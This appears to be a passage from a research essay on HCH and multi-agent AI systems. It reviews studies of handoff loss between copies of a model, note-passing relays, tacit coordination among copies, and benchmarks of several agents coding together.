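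Even a gain over sending no message may have little to do with communication. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduces LatentMAS, describes its transfer of internal states as "lossless", and claims consistent improvements over text. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, apparently using the same model as sender and receiver each time. They replaced the message with one the sender had produced for a different problem and measured how much of the benefit remained.

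On MATH-500, a message about the right problem raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 points, and a message about the wrong problem raised it by 8.3. For the larger model, the gains were 10 and 8.1 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 40 problems. On GSM8K, a message about the wrong problem lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.2 points, and the right content recovered 5.2 of them. Zhang and Emu suggest that communication can help partly by adding computation. They did not test written messages, so their study doesn't show which medium is better, but it does show that a higher score alone doesn't prove the receiver learned what the sender knew.

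The reduction in computation is easier to establish. In the experiments with a visible question, Chen and colleagues estimate about 8 trillion operations per problem when an 8B model sends to a 4B model, compared with 34 trillion with text, because the sender doesn't have to write anything out. The messages are far larger, at 27 to 30 megabytes compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes of text. People also can't read them, and Liu considers readability the decisive advantage of natural language, particularly for safety reviews. Losing it would be a serious drawback for HCH, even if messages were faster, because HCH was meant to help make AI systems trustworthy.

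For plain facts, even different models may need little more than a common vocabulary. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector*, gave sender and receiver models from several makers a fixed list of 221 English words. The sender chose words that described two objects, such as "red" and "sweet", and sent only their positions in the list. The receiver looked up its own internal representation of each word and added it to its state. This worked in all 25 pairings of different models, with 72% to 98.3% of scenes fully correct. Ordinary text did about as well or up to 14 points better. On a version of the Countries task, text scored 87% to 97%, while the word-list method scored 24% to 64%.

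If unrelated models can exchange such facts almost perfectly in plain words, identical weights can add very little to that exchange. They should matter more for habits of interpretation and for methods that only this model has learned.

Li and colleagues did find one kind of content that text conveyed poorly. They gave each object two competing descriptions of different strength, and the receiver had to tell which was stronger. This is a little like the feel a copy might have for a program when it leans towards one suspect without being certain. Varying the strength of the internal signal did better than printing a number beside each word, by 36 points on one model and 34 on another. On the second model, however, expressions of confidence such as "probably" did better than the internal signal by about 9 points.

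## What is lost when one copy takes over another's work

When a task in HCH takes more time than one node has, another copy must continue it. The successor has the same weights and receives a message, but it has none of its predecessor's context. If it does worse than the predecessor would have done with more time, the message may have been too short, or a newcomer may be unable to make full use of someone else's experience. The predecessor may also not yet have understood the task well enough to write a good message of any length.

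These explanations are hard to tell apart on real tasks, because nobody can check what the predecessor had understood. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoids this difficulty by using small text games whose rules the experimenter knows but the players don't. Every player in a chain is a new run of the same language model.

### A game with hidden rules

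Liu built 56 of these games, called worlds. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, with no explanation of what they do or what the goal is. Two of the lamps show the correct dial settings by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the dials match the lamps and the player has made one further move in between. If three moves pass after the start without a correct completion, everything stops. Starting the operation for the first time earns one of the five marks, and four completions earn the rest.

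A player who starts the operation, turns a dial and then sees the game end can't tell whether the button, the dial or the number of moves ended it. Finding out will probably take several attempts.

Liu calls each attempt a life. The agent reads the screen and replies with up to five short actions, repeating this until it wins, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that ends the game. Each world has sixteen versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and the next life always uses a different version. The winning moves from one version win another at most 5% of the time, so a successor gains far more from a rule than from a list of moves. The objects have made-up names, so a model can't guess their purpose from its training.

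Each world also comes with a designer's note that states its rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without the note and 95.8% with it. A writer who knows the rules can therefore explain them in 300 characters, but the wording matters. Several early notes contained every rule, but the model failed until the designer reworded them.

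### Eight lives for one agent or for eight

In Liu's memory condition, one agent plays eight lives in a single conversation and keeps everything in its context. In the relay, eight agents play one life each. Each agent receives a note of at most 300 characters from the one before, plays its life, and writes a new note for the next, drawing only on the old note and its own life. The memory agent and the relay meet the same versions of a world in the same order. The handoff loss is the difference between their average marks in lives five to eight.

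| Model | No information | Relay | Memory | Designer's note | Handoff loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 |

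All six models did worse in the relay, and every 95% interval for the loss excludes zero. The DeepSeek figures cover 31 worlds, and the others cover all 56. The loss ranged from 19% of the memory agent's gain over an agent with no information for GPT-6 Astra to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the relay did about as well as the memory agent had done in its fourth life. For GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek, the eighth agent's performance was closer to the memory agent's in its second or third life. The relays were still improving at the end, so passing notes slowed learning but did not stop it.

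### Separating the causes

Liu added two arrangements that lie between the relay and the memory agent. In the record relay, each agent plays one life but receives the full record of all earlier lives instead of a note. In the compaction relay, each agent plays from a 300-character note, as in the ordinary relay, but after its life ends it can read the full record of every earlier life before writing the next note.

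Call the average scores *R* for the ordinary relay, *C* for the compaction relay, *F* for the record relay and *M* for the memory agent. The handoff loss then divides exactly:

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*).

On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the ordinary relay scored 1.65, the compaction relay 3.47, the record relay 4.29 and the memory agent 4.24. That gives

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82.

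Writing each note from the previous note instead of from the record, which Liu calls repeated compression, lowers the score by 1.82 marks. Fitting the record into 300 characters once lowers it by 0.82. The difference between an agent that played all the lives and fresh agents that only read about the earlier ones was −0.05, and the fresh agents did no worse.

Liu did the same for two other models, again on the ten worlds where each lost most. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

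| Model | Total loss | Repeated compression | One compression | Changing the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | 1.82 (1.16 to 2.42) | 0.82 | −0.05 (−0.57 to 0.53) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | 1.08 (0.40 to 1.84) | 0.72 | −0.49 (−1.00 to −0.01) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.81 (0.23 to 1.38) | 0.92 | 0.30 (−0.25 to 0.84) |

For the two stronger models, repeated compression accounts for 70% and 82% of the loss. GPT-5.6 Terra, however, lost about as much from compressing the record once as from compressing it repeatedly. It seems to be worse at summarising a full record, so giving it the record helps less.

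Liu says that changing the agent does not lower the score. This is a fair summary for the stronger models, although ten worlds is a small sample and the interval for GPT-6.1 Sol is consistent with a drop of half a mark. The claim is less secure for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose fresh agents scored 0.30 lower, and the true drop could be more than twice that.

The ten worlds were chosen for their large losses, so they probably include some where the relay was unlucky or the memory agent lucky. Bad luck in the relay would exaggerate the loss from repeated compression, and good luck for the memory agent would exaggerate the loss from changing agents, which makes the low figures for changing agents more convincing. Liu also ran the compaction relay on more worlds. On all 56 it recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, and on 29 it recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 that GPT-6 Astra had lost,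 so the main result doesn't depend on the ten hardest cases.

This result supports the view that copies need no apprenticeship. The record contained the screens and actions but not the earlier agents' reasoning, so a fresh copy had no account of which ideas its predecessors had considered or why they had tried a particular move. It still did about as well as an agent that had been there throughout. If the memory agent had developed a feel for the world that it could not put into words, the fresh copy apparently acquired something equally useful by reading about the same events.

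This is less certain because Liu says the memory agent kept everything it had "seen and said" but doesn't specify whether that includes the private reasoning such models produce before they answer. If the memory agent had lost its earlier reasoning too, the comparison can't show how much that reasoning was worth.

All this comes from one preprint, and Liu has not released the code, so other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment. The worlds are also tiny compared with real projects. Liu claims only that the separate causes are measurable and that the main conditions ranked in the same order for every model, not that losses of the same size would occur in software engineering.

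### Rules that nobody has worked out yet

In the dial world, suppose the first agent turns a dial after starting the operation and the game ends. It writes a note that players should not touch the dials once the operation has begun. The second agent obeys, presses the completing button too early, hesitates, and also sees the game end. It adds a warning about that button to the note. Both games ended three moves after the start, but neither agent counted the moves, and the note doesn't include the count. A third agent with both game records could compare them and notice this pattern. With only the note, it has two plausible warnings, one of which is false, and no evidence for the real rule.

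Liu's results fit this explanation well. When GPT-6.1 Sol's memory agent can understand a world in one life, it only has to write down the answer. The relay lost only 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that the agent solved within two lives. The loss was 0.62 in the 20 worlds it solved in its third or fourth life, and 1.01 in the 23 it solved later or never.

A model also loses little at a handoff where it has learned almost nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol's largest loss, 2.23 marks, was in worlds with indicators to interpret, like the one with the dials. The four weaker models lost only 0.2 to 0.7 there, because even their memory agents scored no more than 1.9. They lost more in worlds the stronger models found easy. A better model will therefore not necessarily lose less at a handoff, since people will presumably give it harder work.

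The notes show the same pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol's relay notes correctly stated 30% of a world's rules after the first life and 50% after the fifth, then stopped improving. A rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing rule was added in the next note only 14% of the time. On twelve worlds that Liu graded for both arrangements, late notes contained 24% of the rules when the writers had only the previous note and one life, and 47% when the writers could read the record.

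Even with high retention at each handoff, losses can accumulate over a long chain. If each handoff had an 11% chance of losing a rule, independent of earlier handoffs, a rule in the first note would have only a 44% chance of surviving seven handoffs. Some rules are probably much less likely to be lost than others, so the true survival rate should be higher, but later copies in a long chain would still have to rediscover some rules that earlier copies had recorded.

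Giving the writer better instructions hardly helped. On GPT-6.1 Sol's ten worst worlds, where the ordinary relay scored 1.65, asking each agent to revise the note it had inherited raised the score to 1.98. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered it to 1.57. At 1,500 characters, writers told to state what they had verified and what they could not explain scored 3.49, while writers given the plain request scored 3.83.

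A protocol like the one Shah proposed would therefore achieve little here by prescribing what a message should contain. A rule to keep the raw record and show it to whoever writes the next message would recover much of what is lost, and training could teach every copy that rule just as easily.

Allowing notes of 1,500 characters raised the ordinary relay's score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the notes then had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. The results for writers who could read the full record don't quite fit this explanation. They scored 3.47 with 300 characters and no better with 1,500, below the 3.83 of writers who had never seen the record. With only ten worlds, this may be chance, but it leaves some doubt about how much the record adds once notes are long.

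A summary leaves out whatever its writer didn't think worth mentioning, but a record can preserve a detail that nobody has understood, such as the short top lead that the builders in Collins's study copied from working lasers.

### Chains of people

Liu modelled the experiment on *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), a study of human players that had a more encouraging result. The researchers put 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game. After each game, they could add to, edit or delete the message they had inherited before passing it on. They earned a bonus that depended partly on how well the next player did.

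The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more on average. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played the games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average individual, after roughly the same number of lives. Games that were slow to learn alone were also slow to learn in a chain, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two sets of learning curves.

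These players were strangers with very different histories, but they shared a language and knew how video games usually work. That was apparently enough to make the messages useful. If such people can continue each other's work this well, copies may not gain much from their identical training, at least in simple games.

The comparison has some weaknesses, several of which the researchers point out. The individuals came from an earlier study with different pay, and having unlimited lives may have made them more willing to experiment. Each member of a chain also had to start again at the first level, whereas the individuals restarted from the level they had reached.

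Several things could explain why Liu's models did worse in chains and these people didn't. The human players faced the same levels as their predecessors, so a message could describe a route, and many of the rules were probably visible within two lives. Their messages could also be longer, and typically had six sentences by the eighth generation. Editing an inherited message is unlikely to be the main reason, because Liu tried it on GPT-6.1 Sol and it made little difference. Nobody has yet tested people in Liu's worlds, though Liu has made a version they could play.

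Another experiment with people agrees better with Liu. In *Discovering and (occasionally) transmitting abstract knowledge in a crafting game*, Prystawski compared individuals who played 40 rounds with chains of four people who each played ten rounds and left messages for the next player. The individuals' items became significantly more valuable over the rounds, but the chains' items did not. The players had to discover general principles rather than particular facts, and some of their messages were much more helpful than others. It seems that people can also fail to pass on what they only partly understand.

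### Whether the successor has to be a copy

Liu's experiment shows that a fresh copy can take over from a record, but it can't show that the copy succeeds because its weights are the same. Testing that would require giving the record from GPT-6.1 Sol to a different model and comparing that model's score with its own score as a memory agent. Liu reports no such test. If the other model did equally well, the completeness of the record would explain the result better than shared training.

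All six models received the same designer's notes, and each scored at least 4.61 out of 5 with them. Liu drafted the worlds with a coding agent and doesn't name the model behind it, but the six players were all different models, so most of them can't have shared weights with the writer. Liu accepted a world only if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could win with the note, and the designer reworded some notes until it could. The final wording also worked for the five GPT models. So when a writer has found the rules and states them clearly, the reader doesn't need to share its weights. Copies could still have an advantage with notes that are vague or half right, which were much more common in the relays.

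KC and Budathoki (2026) come closer to the missing test in *Handoff Debt*, which studies programming tasks with both kinds of successor. They had a Qwen model start 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests that check each repair. On each task, they interrupted the model after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test, if it got that far. This produced 181 half-finished jobs.

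Another agent then continued each job from the same files. It received either no further information, the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or notes under fixed headings such as remaining uncertainty and recommended next action. The successors were another copy of Qwen, a Gemma model and a Devstral model, all of fairly similar size. KC and Budathoki counted the events each successor needed, where an event is either an action by the model or the result of one.

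With only the files, the Qwen successor needed a median of 99 events. The log reduced this to 41, the summary to 53 and the structured notes to 55. The log reduced the median by 57% for Gemma and 58% for Devstral, compared with 59% for Qwen, so sharing weights with the predecessor made no visible difference to a successor that had the whole log.

The shorter notes, by contrast, saved the Qwen copy 44% to 46% of its events, but saved Gemma only 20% to 33% and Devstral 29% to 30%. This difference appears to support the argument from shared training, which predicts that a copy gets more out of a brief message. But KC and Budathoki also had all three models start the tasks and Devstral take over from each.

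| Devstral takes over from | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 175 events | 73 (−58%) | 123 (−30%) | 125 (−29%) |
| Gemma | 179 events | 97 (−46%) | 141 (−21%) | 131 (−27%) |
| Devstral | 173 events | 95 (−45%) | 133 (−23%) | 137 (−21%) |

Devstral saved fewer events with its own copy's notes than with Qwen's. If shared weights made notes much easier to use, the opposite should have happened. More likely, Qwen writes better notes, makes better use of them, or leaves work that is easier to continue. The comparison isn't strict, because each model reached different points before the interruption. Gemma, for example, ran tests less often. But the results give no reason to think that a copy is a better successor than another competent model.

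The effect on whether the successor finished the repair was smaller. The Qwen copy ended with a correct program 46.4% of the time with only the files and 52.5% with the log. Either kind of notes brought it to about 51%, an improvement too small to separate from chance. Devstral gained more from the log, rising from 34.3% to 49.2%. These tasks are much easier to take over than Liu's worlds, because the successor knows the aim from the start and much of the earlier work is in the files.

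KC and Budathoki found that taking over required the most work when the files did not show what the first agent had learned, as with the rejected tax table in the invoicing example. Qwen successors with only the files needed a median of 122 events when they took over after the first agent had failed a test and tried to respond, compared with 93 to 101 at the earlier points. The files contained the new edit but not the test result that had prompted it.

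Their study covers only single handoffs, so it doesn't measure the effect of repeated summaries. It shows that a short note can be better than a log. In one case, only the successor with structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the fault, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the first agent's repair. In another case, only the successor with the full log succeeded. Agents with logs sometimes wasted effort on old dead ends, and agents with notes sometimes trusted a mistaken interpretation without checking it.

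### When the record is too long to read

HCH cannot simply adopt the record relay, because a node may not have time or space to read the record. Liu's records are short. A typical life lasts 33 moves and a typical opening screen has 187 characters, so seven lives would come to about 43,000 characters if every move produced a screen that long. A present-day model can read this easily, but a person would need around half an hour, which is twice the total time Ought's taxonomy gives a worker.

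Real work produces much longer records. In the study by KC and Budathoki, the successor's first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters when it included the log and about 10,000 with notes. The longest prompt had 471,000 characters. These tasks would take a person between fifteen minutes and four hours, and the first agent had not finished them. A record of several months' work would be far longer.

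Ought's relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, shows what happens when people receive more than they can read. It went about as badly as Shah had forecast. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that 103 programmers volunteered to work on problems from Project Euler. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who had not seen the problem before. In 48 hours of total work, the players started 40 problems and solved four.

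One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the full ten minutes. The document could contain more than anyone had time to use, whereas in Liu's relay too little reached the next agent. The player also said it felt a lot like returning to one of their own abandoned projects, where poor notes meant spending time working out what had already been done. That time was needed even though the same person was on both sides of the handoff.

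The longest chain had 41 players working ten minutes each, or nearly seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but one faulty line in the program remained until the end. Goldhaber and Evans thought the line was hard to find in ten minutes because the problem was large and complicated. A full record of the players' work would not have been enough to solve this, since all of them could already see the faulty line.

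Copies might have done better than these volunteers, who had different habits and had to adjust to each other's code. But copies could also have all tended to overlook the same line. The experiment can't settle this, and it is weak evidence even about people. Only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people, the players were new to the method, and nobody carefully compared them with people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

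The player made the most progress when somebody had already separated out a piece of work that needed no background. In one problem about prime numbers, an earlier player had realised that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Someone could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. HCH is meant to work this way, but the division of work depended on a predecessor who understood enough to know what was needed.

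A commenter suggested that every few turns, one player should spend the whole turn tidying the document for the next. The former player remembered at least one team coming up with this on its own. Liu's results suggest that such an editor would be most useful with access to the raw history, because tidying the latest summary cannot restore observations that earlier editors removed.

In an HCH tree, one node could act as the editor if the record fits into its context, and pass the next worker a short note with a pointer to the record. If the record is too long for any node, the tree has to divide it. The obvious method is for each node to summarise one part and for others to combine the summaries. This again produces summaries of summaries, though fewer in a row. Merging the summaries of eight records in pairs takes three rounds to produce a single note, whereas a chain of eight agents rewrites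 its note seven times.

Every summary could still omit the detail that matters. If eight nodes each summarise one life in the dial world, none has a reason to report that its game ended exactly three moves after the start. A node that suspects a time limit can ask each one to count its moves. Without that suspicion, it could still ask for the last five moves before every ending and compare the answers, which is a sensible routine for any unexplained failure. Training could give every copy that routine, but the tree can use it only if somebody has kept records of the moves.

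## Whether copies working at the same time make matching choices

A copy that takes over from another can read what its predecessor did, but copies working at the same time have no finished work from each other to read. In HCH they also can't send each other messages. Each has to settle whatever its question left open, and the node above them has to fit the results together.

Suppose the first copy in the invoicing example asks a second copy to rewrite the discount function and a third to rewrite the tax function, which uses the discounted total. It tells both that amounts are in pence, but not whether to round after the discount or only at the end, how to round exactly half a penny, or whether an empty order should produce a zero or an error. Each of these questions has more than one reasonable answer. But if the discount function reports an empty order as an error and the tax function expects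 a zero, the program crashes, even though each function works by itself.

Members of a human team pick up the same habits from each other, so they rarely write them down. Copies of one model have the same habits without any contact, so one might expect their work to fit together.

### Ten unstated choices

Suppose the two tasks share ten open choices with two options each, and each copy independently takes the usual option with probability 0.9. The copies agree on a choice if both take the usual option or both take the unusual one, which has probability

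0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Two copies that agree on each choice with probability 0.82 agree on all ten with probability 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. Two workers choosing at random would do so with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The shared leaning makes complete agreement about 140 times as likely, but the copies still differ on at least one choice about six times out of seven. With three copies, the chance of complete agreement falls to 4%. For two copies to agree on all ten 95% of the time, each would have to take the usual option about 99.7% of the time.

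Real choices are not independent, because a copy that starts in one programming style will probably keep to it. This makes complete agreement more likely than calculated. Developers can also make a model always take its most likely option instead of choosing partly at random, so that two copies that read the same text make the same ten choices. But parallel nodes read different questions, and a copy working on discounts may favor a different rounding method than one working on tax.

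### The Flappy Bird example

Developers who divide work among AI agents have run into this problem. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) draws on his experience at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. He imagines an agent building a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. It asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first produces a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second produces a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird.

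The subagents probably know enough about Flappy Bird, since a current model's training data includes plenty about it, but the subtasks don't mention the game's name. An obvious remedy is to send both subagents the original request. Yan replies that real requests usually come out of a long conversation, in which any detail may affect what the task means. His first principle is therefore that agents should share their full histories, not only individual messages.

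Even then, the bird and the background may have different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. His second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". He advised developers to use a single agent that does everything in order, with a second model to compress the history if it grows too long.

Shared training should help a good deal with the second problem in this example, because two copies that know they are cloning Flappy Bird both know what it looks like. They wouldn't know this about a newly invented game. The example is hypothetical, and Yan doesn't say whether the subagents run on the same model.

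Another of Yan's cases did involve different models. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe a change and a small one carry it out. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous, perhaps partly because the two models had been trained differently. By 2025, according to Yan, a single model more often did both jobs.

### Picking the same option without talking

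Researchers have directly tested how often models make the same choice when they can't communicate. The tests come from work on focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out to everyone. For example, people trying to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger often say 1, 50 or 100.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave language models the questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question was a short list, such as five times of the week or five place names. Under "pick", the player chose one. Under "guess", the player tried to name a partner's choice, and under "coordinate", both players tried to choose the same thing. Random choice would give a score of 1. On a question with five options, a score of 5 means everyone chose the same one.

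| Players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The "pick" results are the most relevant to HCH, because a node settling a small matter of style usually doesn't realise it has a partner to match. When told to pick, the models matched each other far more often than people did. On a five-option question, the Nottingham scores would mean that 44% of pairs of Llama runs agreed, compared with 24% of pairs of people and 20% by chance. The runs therefore share leanings, but more than half of the pairs would still disagree.

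True copies would probably score higher. The Llama scores combine three versions of the model, and the Qwen scores combine two. Aharon and colleagues report that outputs vary less when the models are more closely related. They also shuffled the options, which lowers the score of a model that tends to pick the first one.

People improved more than the Llama models once they knew they had to match someone, going from 1.20 to 2.18 in Nottingham while the models went from 2.21 to 2.50. The models seem to have matched mostly because they already had the same preferences, and to have gained little from thinking about the partner. More reasoning didn't help, and one model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

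A simple rule sometimes helped much more. On a question with the options Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match mostly chose Florida, and the models tended to choose whichever came first. When the prompt recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models under "pick" almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 4.96 out of 5. This supports Shah's idea of a protocol that every copy learns. But under "coordinate", the same rule brought the score to only 2.86, so mentioning a partner apparently led the models to ignore the rule in some runs.

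### A signal with no agreed meaning

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found a similar effect in a two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but the players have never agreed what the light means. She can instead remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, at a loss of 5 points. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also end the game for a point or less.

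Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If Alice signals with the light and Bob guesses, and the probability that they interpret it in the same way is *q*, they can expect

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10.

This is more than 5 only if *q* is above 0.75. Two copies that each chose the usual interpretation with probability 0.9 would have *q* = 0.82 and would expect 6.4 points, so the light would be worth the risk for them. Strangers with no common leaning would have *q* = 0.5 and would expect 0 points.

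Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it coordinated with itself. But when it played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob, GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as a warning that naturally meant a dog.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical instance of the same model. If a model consistently treats one interpretation as the natural one, this information should let it score the full 10 points, but most did worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but now did so in about 5%. Otherwise it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B had almost always removed the wall, but now did so only about half the time when they saw a dog.

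This is the most direct evidence against relying only on the fact that two nodes are copies. The models relied on a common understanding that most of them didn't have. Their mistake also differs from a sender's failure to mention the pence, since there was no fact to pass on. Bob needed to know a decision that Alice had only just made, and he could have inferred it from their identical weights only if the model always made that decision the same way.

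Models also wrote programs that specified what both players should do. Such a program nearly always works when paired with itself. Hayler and colleagues generated several programs from each of five models, and average scores fell clearly when they paired different programs by the same model. Some programs used alphabetical order, which matched "cat" with "on". Others treated the light as a binary digit, so "off" meant 0 and went with the first animal. In a variant with the symbols A, C, 1 and 2, nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, and scores were almost perfect.

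The strength of a leaning is hard to predict. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs for a game where players could match on the lever with the highest reward or on one marked with a big red arrow. It relied on the meaning of the labels in all six runs. In a related game with the same kind of conflict, it did so in three runs out of six. Copies of Claude would have matched in the first game but often made different choices in the second.

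An instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the models consistently remove the wall. The instruction also reduced GPT-5.2's failures in five of nine games and Grok 4.1 Fast's in six, but it made the models too cautious in games where the players could have established a convention as they played. Without the instruction, newer models did not do reliably better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

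### When copies should choose differently

Matching choices are sometimes a problem because copies end up doing the same work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent (Claude Opus 4) that sends several subagents (Claude Sonnet 4) to search the web at the same time. At first the lead gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025.

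All the subagents knew how to search, but they didn't know what the others had decided to search for. Their shared leaning toward the same choices, which helps copies agree on a rounding rule, made duplicate searches more likely. Suppose two workers must each choose one part of a two-part task without consulting each other. If they choose at random, they cover both parts half the time. If they are copies that each take the more obvious part with probability 0.9, they cover both parts only 18% of the time.

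Anthropic's developers solved this by making the lead write much fuller instructions, which gave each subagent an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. A parent node in HCH can do the same, since it writes all the subquestions. But this suggests that a message to a capable model can't be much shorter than a briefing for a new employee, at least when several recipients have to divide a subject between them. The lead and the subagents were different models, so this isn't evidence about what a lead can leave out when it writes to a copy of itself.

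Anthropic's multi-agent system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent in the company's own tests. For example, it identified the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. That task can be divided by company, and the answers only have to go into one list. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of teamwork, because multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On another test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for this approach, because fewer of its parts are independent.

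### Two agents and one program

Programming is therefore a harder test. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are always compatible, but they usually require changes to overlapping code. Each agent sees only its own feature's description and works on a separate copy of the files, though the two can exchange messages. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model. For comparison, a single agent received both descriptions and did all the work.

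| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

GPT-5 completed both features in 315 tasks when it worked alone, but pairs of its copies completed only 183, so a lack of programming skill can't explain the difference. Khatua and colleagues also tried larger groups on 46 of the tasks. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four.

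In one task, two agents each had to add a setting to a function that groups items in a list, such as users by city. The first agent's setting controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as different, and the second's reversed the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about who would edit which lines. The first agent made the function ignore capitalization by default, as the program's sorting function already did. The second agent included this setting in its own version to prevent a clash, but reported the opposite default. The merged program failed, which one more sentence about the default would have prevented.

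This was mostly an unseen decision, because the second agent had no description of the first agent's feature. Better know-how might still have helped, since programmers who have to guess a default often check what similar functions do, and the second agent could have checked the sorting function.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the largest group, 42%, an agent clearly described its plan, but its partner worked as if the plan would not be carried out. For example, one agent announced exactly where it would insert a piece of code, and the other wrote its own part as if that code would not exist.

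The last two groups don't fit the view that copies lack only each other's context, because the agents had the relevant information but didn't use it properly. They seem to have lacked know-how about working with a partner. Training could supply this know-how, but until it does, every copy will lack it.

Being able to send messages made almost no difference. Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without it, and pairs of Claude agents did slightly better without it. HCH's ban on messages between branches would therefore not have hurt these models' performance, though only because they used messages so badly. All the pairs were copies, so the study can't show whether two different models would have clashed more.

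Results for a newer model are mixed. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports two sets of results for pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents whose changes a third model merged. In one set, the pairs passed 16% of tasks when neither agent knew about the other, 26% when they knew, and 20% when they could also exchange messages. In the other set, they passed 54%, 57% and 63% under the same conditions. The merging method mattered about as much. When the agents knew about each other, pairs in both sets passed 8 percentage points more tasks if a model merged their changes than if standard merging software did.

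### One writer and many helpers

Cognition came to rely on arrangements that avoid having several agents write at once. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that models had become much better at using tools and summarising their work for others, but that groups of agents all changing the same program were still little used in practice. Large demonstrations, such as a web browser written by many agents, had a simple test of success that most software lacks. In the arrangements that worked, one agent made the changes while others advised it.

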